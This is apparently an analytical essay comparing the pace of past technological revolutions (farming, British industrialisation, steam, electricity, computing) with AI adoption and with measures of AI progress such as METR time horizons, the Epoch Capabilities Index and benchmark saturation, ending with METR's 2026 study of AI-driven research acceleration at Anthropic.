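| Roodman's curve as fitted | 10% | infinite from 2047 |
| Roodman's curve restarted from actual growth in 2019 | 4.6% | 6 |
| Hanson's industrial mode, with no new jump | 4.7% | 4.2 |

Roodman's curve as fitted is the easiest to test, and it is already failing. The restarted curve would take longer to check. It implies that growth will reach 10% a year by about 2050 and will be clearly faster each decade until then.

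Hanson's account is much harder to test. Its growth forecast for 2028 differs from the restarted curve's by far less than growth normally varies from year to year. Its most important prediction is a sudden jump, and the figures for world output would barely show it coming. If the economy is still doubling every fifteen or twenty years in 2050, that will be strong evidence against both versions of Roodman's curve, but Hanson could still say that the next mode has yet to begin.

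## How fast were earlier technological revolutions?

Hanson expects the next jump in growth to take about five years, but nobody who saw the jump to farming or to industry begin lived to see it end. Growth rates averaged over centuries don't show this, so it helps to look at how much changed in seventy years, a long human life.

### Farming

People in the Fertile Crescent were cultivating wild cereals by about 11,000 years ago. Ripe wild wheat scatters its seeds, while domestic wheat holds them until someone threshes it, and archaeologists can tell the two apart in charred remains. Tanno and Willcox (2006), in *How Fast Was Wild Wheat Domesticated?*, found that the domestic form emerged about 9,500 years ago and that the wild form was still common in fields 2,000 years later.

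In 1971, Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza estimated from the dates of early farming sites that farming spread across Europe at roughly a kilometre a year. At that rate, it would have advanced about seventy kilometres in a seventy-year lifetime. It took about 3,000 years to get from Anatolia to Britain.

Population grew just as slowly. Kremer's figures give a growth rate of 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1. At that rate, a village of 200 people would grow to 205 in seventy years, and nobody could have noticed the change amid the normal variation in births, deaths and harvests. Yet the rate was at least fifty times the earlier rate, so a chart of growth rates over a million years shows a leap.

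Farming may not have caused all of the population growth that accompanied it. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly used the number of dated archaeological remains to estimate past population in *Agriculture, Population Growth, and Statistical Analysis of the Radiocarbon Record* (2016). They found that foragers in what are now Wyoming and Colorado grew by about 0.04% a year, as fast as European societies that were taking up farming. Radiocarbon counts are an indirect measure, but if these are right, something besides farming must have contributed, perhaps the warmer and steadier climate after the ice age.

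### Industrial Britain

Later estimates suggest that the British economy grew gradually, rather than taking off in the late eighteenth century as historians once thought. Deane and Cole (1962) put the growth of output at about 3% a year between 1801 and 1831. Crafts and Harley (1992), in *Output Growth and the British Industrial Revolution*, reduced this to 1.9%. They argued that cotton and iron grew very fast but were small parts of an economy that otherwise changed little. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2015) rebuilt the national accounts in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* and also found gradual growth. The last two rows of the table come from their figures for output per head in 1750, 1800 and 1850, with population growth added to get total output.

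| Period | Output, % a year | Output per head, % a year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | 0.6 | about 0 | Crafts and Harley |
| 1780–1801 | 1.4 | 0.4 | Crafts and Harley |
| 1801–1831 | 1.9 | 0.5 | Crafts and Harley |
| 1750–1800 | about 1.1 | 0.4 | Broadberry and colleagues |
| 1800–1850 | about 2.1 | 0.7 | Broadberry and colleagues |

By Crafts and Harley's figures, someone who lived from 1760 to 1830 would have seen output per head rise by only about a quarter. Most of the increase in total output came from population growth.

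On a chart of 10,000 years, the period from 1760 to 1850 takes up less than 1% of the width, so the line looks vertical there. But for people at the time, the average yearly gain was far smaller than the difference between a good harvest and a bad one. Malthus and Ricardo, two of the best economists of the age, wrote in the middle of the Industrial Revolution and expected growth to end.

National averages can also hide sudden change for particular groups, such as weavers during the Industrial Revolution. When the spinning jenny made yarn cheap in the 1760s, demand for weavers rose and so did their wages. Power looms later ruined the hand-loom weavers, whom Friedrich Engels found in the slums of Manchester working eighteen hours a day for collapsing wages. Kishtainy (2025) describes this history in *A New Industrial Revolution?* and also reports the economic historian Robert Allen's finding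 that real wages in general stagnated for decades while output per worker rose. Wages began to keep pace with output only after the middle of the nineteenth century.

### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam power added to the growth of British labour productivity after that. A general-purpose technology is one that people use and improve across most of the economy.

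| Period | Steam's contribution, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

The contribution peaked about a century after the patent. Even then it was less than half a percentage point a year.

The early figures are small mainly because a technology's effect on the whole economy is roughly the productivity gain in the industries that use it multiplied by their share of output. If an industry with 2% of output raises its productivity by 5% a year, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the economy's annual productivity growth. Early steam engines also burned so much coal that they were too expensive to run for many uses, and the largest gains came only with high-pressure steam after 1850.

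A second reason, according to Kishtainy, is that people had to reorganise their work. Steam power meant moving workers into factories, electricity meant redesigning production lines, and computers meant changing how offices ran.

### Electricity

The economist Paul David explained this kind of delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He was responding to Robert Solow's 1987 remark that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David pointed out that someone in 1900 could have said the same about electricity.

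Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They supplied a little over half by the early 1920s, and manufacturing productivity did not surge until then.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, and the whole shaft turned even if only one machine was in use. Owners built heavy factories with several floors to keep the shafts short. The first owners to electrify usually replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the factory otherwise unchanged, so early electrification brought little advantage, as O'Reilly recounts.

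The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order materials moved through the factory. Since no shafts hung from the roof, a single-storey building with a light roof was enough. One part of the plant could also stop for repairs while the rest kept working.

Redesigning a factory around smaller electric motors required a new building, and owners had no reason to pull down a sound old one. Architects and engineers also had to learn the new designs, and electricity had to become cheap, which happened only once large regulated utilities replaced many small generators. David attributed about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth during the 1920s to the spread of these motors. Most of the decades of delay were therefore spent on complementary changes, and a better dynamo in 1890 would not have shortened the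 delay much.

Computers seem to have raised productivity sooner than steam or electricity did. Kishtainy calls the productivity gains from computers unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early impact of steam. American productivity growth picked up around 1995, about 24 years after the first commercial microprocessor, compared with about forty years after Pearl Street for electricity and eighty or more after Watt for steam. The regularity of this series depends on the starting dates. Steam's delay becomes about 140 years if we count from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, and the computer's becomes fifty if we count from the electronic computers of the 1940s. Extending the series would suggest a delay of ten or fifteen years for AI, but we could count that from ChatGPT's release in 2022 or from the first neural networks in the 1950s.

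### The steady American record

The United States adopted electricity, the internal combustion engine, modern chemicals, computers and the internet after 1870. Jones (2016), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, shows that income per head still grew steadily, averaging about 2% a year, from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014 (in 2009 dollars).

The growth rate did vary a little. Jones gives 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.2% from 1929 to 2007, with a slower period of 1.8% between 1973 and 1995, while computers were spreading through offices. None of these technologies doubled the growth rate for a generation. This suggests that each one kept growth going as the gains from older technologies ran out. If AI affects growth this century as electricity did in the last, growth will stay at about 2%, as one should expect when extrapolating from past general-purpose technologies.

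But the American record begins after the rate had already risen.

| Case | Growth rate, % a year | Change over 70 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| World population, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037 | up 2.6% |
| British output per head, 1750–1800 | 0.39 | up 32% |
| British output per head, 1800–1850 | 0.73 | up 67% |
| US income per head since 1870 | 2 | 4 times as much |

These are different quantities, since income per head barely grew before modern times, but they give an idea of what people could have noticed. An ordinary person would have been certain to see the world become richer only in the period covered by the last row.

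### How fast AI is spreading

AI is gaining users much faster than steam or electricity did. Altman said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its release. *Preparing Workers for an Uncertain AI Future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms telling the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

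That is about six percentage points a year. The share of American factory power that came from electric motors rose by about two points a year between 1899 and the early 1920s, roughly a third of that rate. But the two figures measure different things. The electricity figure measures how much of the work motors did, while the Census counts a firm as an AI user even if only one employee uses a chatbot to draft letters.

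The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion." A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. They note that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, less than 1% of users used one on a given day.

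They also object to a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, far faster than Facebook, Netflix and others. Social networks are nearly useless until a person's friends join, and Netflix charged a subscription. The first two months also capture only people curious enough to try something everyone is talking about. They argued that growth had then slowed, since ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later, but that number has since quadrupled to Altman's figure of 800 million. Their larger point still holds, because two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work.

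The best-known figures on hours of use are now two years old. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, two years after it reached the mass market. Personal computers had reached 20% after three years. But the same people used AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Assuming that AI makes an hour of work about a quarter more productive, the study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Even with that generous assumption, the gain was less than a year's normal growth.

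Surveys of the same profession can produce very different results. AI as Normal Technology cites one by the American Medical Association in which 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, cites another in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Medicine can't have changed that much between the two surveys, so they must have used different questions or sampled different doctors. Quoting only one figure can therefore make adoption look slow or fast.

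The wider economy still looks much as it did. The economist Noah Smith argued in his newsletter, Noahpinion, in 2026 that machines smarter than people had arrived, yet people still commuted, sat at computers and collected their pay. Productivity growth was decent but unremarkable. An observer of American factories in 1905 could have written something similar about the dynamo.

### The case that AI is normal

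Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects on the economy will follow the older pattern and take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their joint essay, Narayanan separates four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into a product, such as an editor that helps to write software. Next, early users work out what it is good for, and finally organisations, industries and laws adapt. The factories David described were stuck at the last stage for most of their forty years.

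Different things slow each stage, and better AI removes only some of them. American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone involved knows the drawbacks. *AI as Normal Technology* also reports that AI often speeds up work that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation holds up the slow part. In law and science, competition can cancel out the gain. If both sides in a lawsuit produce twice as many documents, neither the court nor the public is better off.

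They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities improve rapidly, so they were puzzled when readers disappointed by GPT-5 came round to their view. For the same reason, they don't think a breakthrough should count against their forecast. This is consistent, but it means that measures of use and output are the main evidence that could prove them wrong. They accept that AI feels different from earlier technologies. People adopted the internet over years, as computers became cheaper and websites multiplied, so they learned gradually. But a new AI capability reaches everyone on the same day, and each person has to decide at once whether to use it.

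Kapoor and Narayanan's argument covers economic effects much better than harm. In May 2026, they repeated in *AI as Normal Technology* that diffusion limits the effect on jobs, but added that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A criminal can use AI to break into a computer system without consulting employees or rebuilding a factory.

### The objection that earlier technologies did no research

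AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the wrong adopters. Hospitals and courts are cautious, but the fastest users will set the pace, and the most important of these are the AI companies. Their staff know how to use the latest models, few regulations stand in the way, and they want AI to do AI research. If that works, the resulting systems might help remove the obstacles elsewhere, for instance by designing robots or persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy.

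Steam and electricity did not help design their own improvements. An electric motor could run a workshop in which people built better motors, but people had to work out how to improve them. In *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, Qi (2026) draws a more general distinction between earlier tools, which made researchers more efficient, and AI, which may become a collaborator that helps decide what to study. Qi's test is whether a system contributes as much to a project as a graduate student who would be named as a co-author.

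Kishtainy notes that earlier industrial revolutions also brought new methods of invention. During the first, people found ways to turn scientific knowledge into useful products. Computers later changed research in fields from crystallography to chip design, but American growth stayed near 2% a year. So for AI to raise growth far above past rates, it would have to automate so much research that the number of human researchers no longer limited the pace.

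Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even self-improving AI would face external limits. They compare AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which needed more than two decades because mistakes on the road kill people. AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay must come from machines learning inefficiently from data, which can improve. But developers would still have to show that a faster learner rarely kills anyone, and measuring rare accidents takes many miles of driving. Software that improves other software can be tested much more quickly, so the comparison with cars is weaker there.

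The two sides are closer on the central question than the titles of their papers suggest. AI Futures Project agrees that self-improvement will not begin at a sudden moment, but expects growth to become extremely fast. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The objection therefore succeeds if AI can automate most of AI research and the gains carry over to the rest of the economy. Steam and electricity provide a good deal of evidence about how gains carry over, but none about whether AI can automate AI research.

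Effects that arrive slowly are not necessarily ordinary. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for moving from "impacts arrive gradually" to the conclusion that AI is continuous with past technologies. Farming shows why this doesn't follow. It arrived so gradually that no farmer could have noticed the growth in population, yet the long-run growth rate rose many times over, perhaps because of farming. AI could likewise take forty years to spread and leave the world economy growing at 10% a year.

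### Earlier intelligence explosions

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) look for precedents long before steam power. They argue that intelligence has already exploded several times, each time because minds began working together in a new way rather than because individual brains improved.

Their first example is the intelligence of primates, which grew with the size of the social group, not the difficulty of the habitat. Language came next and allowed knowledge to build up over generations without each person having to rediscover it, an effect the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls a cultural ratchet. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored this shared intelligence in institutions that outlived their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, and in that sense the system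 was more intelligent than he was.

Evans and colleagues see AI as the next step, because language models learn from the written record of this cooperation. They cite their own work on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose reasoning appears to take the form of a debate between several points of view. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, accuracy on hard problems improved. From this they predict an explosion that looks like a growing city, with billions of people and even more AI agents, and they consider the idea of a single machine redesigning itself into a godlike intelligence almost certainly mistaken.

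These precedents are closer to Kremer's loop, in which more people produce more ideas. They do not fit Good's definition of an intelligence explosion, because primates did not design more intelligent primates and bureaucracies did not design their successors at an ever faster pace.

The precedents point to very slow change. Primate groups and brains grew over millions of years. In 1820, about five thousand years after the Sumerians began to write, well under a fifth of the world's adults could read. If AI follows these examples, it will transform everything, but much more slowly than electricity transformed factories. Evans and colleagues say that an intelligence explosion is in a very real sense already here, which is true on their definition, but that definition also implies that it has been here for most of human history.

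Authors also choose which revolutions to count, and those who begin with a theory of what matters find precedents that fit it, as with the milestones of Modis and Panov. Qi counts life, language and AI as the three great changes in how the Earth handles information, and treats writing as part of language. Hanson counts farming and industry, which are not on Qi's list.

### Choosing the comparison

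Fisher and Severini argue that this kind of choice underlies the whole debate. They divide the participants into transformationalists, who expect AI to remake society, and skeptics. The two camps mostly agree about how the technology works, but they disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how long a period to use for predictions, and what path technology follows over the long run. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his forecast of AI's effects to ten years, while Kurzweil begins his trend with the Big Bang.

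Fisher and Severini compare the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold innovations back. If bottlenecks grow faster, progress stagnates. If the two grow at the same rate, progress is steady. If innovations grow faster, each makes the next one easier and the world heads for a singularity. Historical data support all three outcomes, depending on the starting point we choose.

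| Comparison | What happened | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| US productivity since the 1970s | mostly slow growth despite computers | bottlenecks win |
| US income since 1870 | about 2% a year through several technologies | AI keeps growth steady |
| Steam and electricity in factories | gains after 40 to 100 years | large effects, but late |
| Farming and industry | the growth rate rose many times over | growth may speed up greatly |
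| Language and writing | very slow spread, enormous effects | little about the next few decades |

A skeptic who picks the second row and a transformationalist who picks the fourth can both cite history as support. The choice of curve affects the conclusion in the same way. Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72% of the population, though he warned that the figure was only notional. Fisher and Severini point out that American use has since passed 90%. An S-curve was reasonable for a share that can't exceed 100%, but Modis could not determine the ceiling from it.

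Fisher and Severini claim that the answers to their three questions are "not liable to scientific proof". That is probably right for a forecast about 2100, but too pessimistic about whether we can choose a suitable historical comparison. Factories were slow to adopt electricity for reasons that David identified, such as buildings that had not worn out and engineers who had not learned the new designs. We can check whether similar obstacles hold back each use of AI. A hospital has many of them, so the electric factory is a good guide to how fast it will change, but a laboratory that uses AI to write and test its own software has far fewer.

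## How does recent AI progress look over longer periods?

If AI is breaking with the pattern of steam and electricity, measurements of the AI systems themselves should show it long before factories or hospitals do. But few such measurements cover more than a year or two, because AI systems soon get nearly full marks on any test, and researchers then write a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* illustrates the problem by comparing GPT-2, which could barely get through a coherent paragraph in 2019, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote complex programs in 2025. Nobody has built a test that is easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

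### Measuring AI in hours of human work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), a paper from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, proposed a common scale that rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks that nobody has completed under timed conditions, it estimates the time. Each AI system then tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

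p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time t, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had roughly this ratio, with a 50% horizon of twelve hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

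The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI system can work alone. AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that the human testers were new to the tasks. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because a computer must be able to check the answer.

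### Three growth rates from one table

The original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, *Time Horizon 1.1*, and reported the doubling time for three periods, all ending with Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the doubling times.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | A one-hour horizon after two years |
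|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 13 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 7 times | 48 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | about 300 hours |

One forecast is 13 hours, less than two working days, and the other is 300 hours, nearly eight working weeks. Both come from the same table and assume steady exponential growth, so they differ only in how far back the data go.

The longer record makes recent AI progress look unusually fast because growth was slower before 2023. The models since 2024, taken alone, show steady, very rapid growth and no acceleration. But the three growth rates are not independent, since each period contains the shorter ones, and METR gives no margin of error for the rate over the shortest period.

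The choice of tasks also affects the forecast. With METR's earlier task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, so a one-hour time horizon would grow to about 100 hours in two years. The new tasks nearly tripled that forecast. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new set better but admits that it had no rigid rule for choosing the tasks.

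Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour when it came out in February 2025. From that starting point, the three rates predict horizons of about 7, 19 and 78 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, the update puts Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. If that second-hand figure for the horizon is right, the rate since 2019 predicted a horizon that was much too short, and the rate since 2024 predicted one that was too long. The comparison is rough because the update uses yet another set of tasks.

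Either hyperbolic growth or a single change from a slower exponential to a faster one would shrink the doubling time from 196 days to 131 and then 89. METR found that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did.

### Limits of the later figures

METR trusts its recent estimates less than its older ones because the best systems now complete nearly all its tasks. In May 2026, it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those.

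In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR tried other reasonable ways to analyse the same data. It had just corrected a mistake that had inflated the newest horizons by up to 20%. The choice of tasks in the set created more uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. For instance, when METR left out the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from twelve hours to about seven.

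Curve fitting can also give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR counted all the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon dropped from twelve hours to nine. A few failures on trivial tasks flatten the whole curve, so it reaches the 50% mark at a longer task length.

These errors matter less over a long period than a short one. An error of a factor of two is equal to one doubling, and there were twelve or thirteen doublings between 2019 and the end of 2025. But at the fastest rate in the table there are only about four doublings in a year, so the same error could badly distort a comparison between this year's models and last year's.

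The November update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train AI systems by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check them. A time horizon measured mainly on such tasks may therefore grow faster than general ability.

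In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI completes in real research there are far shorter than METR's trend implies. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of the trend would predict. Four months is a very short period, and the work that employees give to AI changes as they learn what it can do. But his data cover messy work that METR's original tasks left out.

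### An index with no natural unit

The research group Epoch AI measures progress differently. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, as researchers call standard tests for AI. The method assumes that each system has an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and that the score depends on the gap between them:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D))),

where a is a constant for each benchmark. Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the scores together. Systems that took both an old test and a new one link the two, so the index can cover several years.

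In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch's September 2026 update gives about 14 points a year over the previous two years. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rise of about 16 points a year. As with the time horizon, a chart that begins in 2023 shows an acceleration, but the last two years alone form nearly a straight line.

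Epoch AI also looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability and found it in three. The fourth, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed none. For the three that accelerated, the best fit was two straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary ones. Several other curves also fitted well. These data look more like a new method raising the rate of progress once than like progress that keeps speeding itself up.

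It is harder to say what "90% faster" means, because a one-point rise on the index doesn't correspond to a one-unit increase in anything we can identify in the world. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year until it reaches 126, and by 15 points a year after that. If we count each point above 126 as 8/15 of a point, the line becomes straight and the acceleration disappears, though every system keeps its rank. Epoch has a reason not to rescale the index this way, because its formula would then fit the benchmark scores less well. But the formula is a convenient assumption about how scores depend on ability, and a different assumption could change the shape of the line. This is a practical example of Walsh's objection that the growth of intelligence depends on how we measure it.

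Measuring progress in hours of human work has a similar problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

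The fastest rate in METR's table, a doubling every 89 days, is based on data since 2024. Those data include this easy stretch, where a small gain in ability produced a large gain in the horizon. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 113 days, which is slower than the rate in the table but still much faster than the average since 2019.

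### Why benchmark scores seem to explode

AI progress looks most dramatic in charts of scores on a single benchmark. In July 2025, when Epoch introduced FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best system solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning the problems could no longer distinguish the best systems from one another.

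Steady improvement would produce the same effect. A score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19 of solving a problem, and 97.6% means odds of about 41 to 1. The odds would go from the first figure to the second if they rose by 61% every month. The table shows the scores this constant rate would have produced.

| Months after July 2025 | Score |
|---|---|
| −12 | 0.02% |
| 0 | 5% |
| 3.5 | 22% |
| 7 | 59% |
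| 10.5 | 89% |
| 14 | 98% |

A chart of these benchmark scores is flat for a year, climbs steeply and then levels off. Because a score can't go below zero or above 100%, the chart shows a climb that looks like a breakthrough and a plateau that looks like a limit. Researchers also design new benchmarks to be just too hard for current systems, so most benchmarks are introduced shortly before the steep climb.

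The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test. The score of 5% was on the original 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. No system can reliably get full marks on a test with wrong answers in its key, so some of the final gain, to 97.6%, was possible only because Epoch had corrected the test.

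Recent scores on ARC-AGI-3 can be explained without an acceleration in progress. The benchmark consists of small interactive puzzles with unexplained rules, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.5% at its release in March 2026, 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. If we treat the scores as chances of success, the odds roughly tripled every month both before and after July, although the monthly gain rose from about 7 percentage points to 24. The odds are only a rough guide because the benchmark also rewards solving a puzzle in few moves, and three scores are too few to establish a trend.

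On the same day in September, Astra also scored 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it remembers. The lower score came from a standard harness that is the same for all companies' models, and the higher one from a harness adapted to OpenAI's system. Measured in odds, changing the harness made a bigger difference than all the progress from March to September. A chart that runs from 0.5% to 99.9% therefore mixes better models with better harnesses. Both are real improvements, but only scores from the standard harness can be compared over time.

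### From adding machines to AI training

Computing itself has a much longer record. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared machines with nineteenth-century clerks who calculated by hand. He found that performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the measure, which is 41 to 46 doublings. Progress sped up sharply around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. Even if all the improvement had come in the sixty years after 1946, performance would have doubled only every 16 to 18 months.

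Kurzweil saw a steadier acceleration in similar data. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he wrote that the computing speed a dollar buys had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and by 2001 every year. If the doubling time had continued to shrink, it would now be months. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) found a doubling time of about two and a half years between 2006 and 2021 for graphics processors, the chips most used in AI. The two studies cover different kinds of machine, but the doubling time clearly did not keep shrinking.

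Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the amount of computing used to train more than a hundred AI systems built since the 1950s. By their estimate, it doubled about every 20 months until 2010, roughly in step with improvements in chips, and about every six months after that.

Computing use that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year, while the price trend for graphics processors provides only about 1.3-fold growth. The remaining factor of three came mostly from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. The present boom is therefore a break in the seventy-year trend, but much of the break comes from higher spending, since cheaper computing contributed no more than it had for decades.

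Progress in AI has been much less regular than progress in computing. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Early programs proved theorems and solved puzzles but failed when problems grew larger or less tidy. The American government cut funding for machine translation after a critical report in 1966, and the British government cut funding for most university AI research after another in 1973.

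Funding for AI recovered around 1980 with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of them, XCON, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it an estimated $40 million a year. Japan began a ten-year national project to build intelligent computers. But companies found the rules expensive to maintain and useless in unforeseen situations, and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987. A second slump lasted into the 1990s.

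AI research stalled for years in both slumps, even though computing kept getting cheaper at much the same rate. METR's series begins in 2019 and lies entirely within one boom, so we can't use it to estimate how likely another slump is.

The older slumps are still an imperfect precedent. Expert systems had no equivalent of the time horizon, a measure that improved by a similar factor year after year, and buying more computers did not by itself make them better. The closest similarity is that expert systems handled tidy work better than untidy work. METR's results on judgment and Naam's figures from OpenAI suggest that today's systems do too, although they cope with far more disorder than XCON could.

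### METR's study of Anthropic

Companies often use new models for months before releasing them, so public measurements can lag behind. Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees.

In a report published on 5 November and quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company had therefore made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

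METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of it. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, it would have been 1.2 without AI. AI would then make Anthropic's research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and METR saw only early signs of AI doing important work alone.

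Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had earlier doubted similar polls because a METR experiment found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. The models in that experiment, from early 2025, slowed experienced programmers down. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) wrote that newer models do speed them up, but that it could no longer measure by how much. METR thinks its data understate the gain because some programmers refused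 to take part or kept certain work out of the study.

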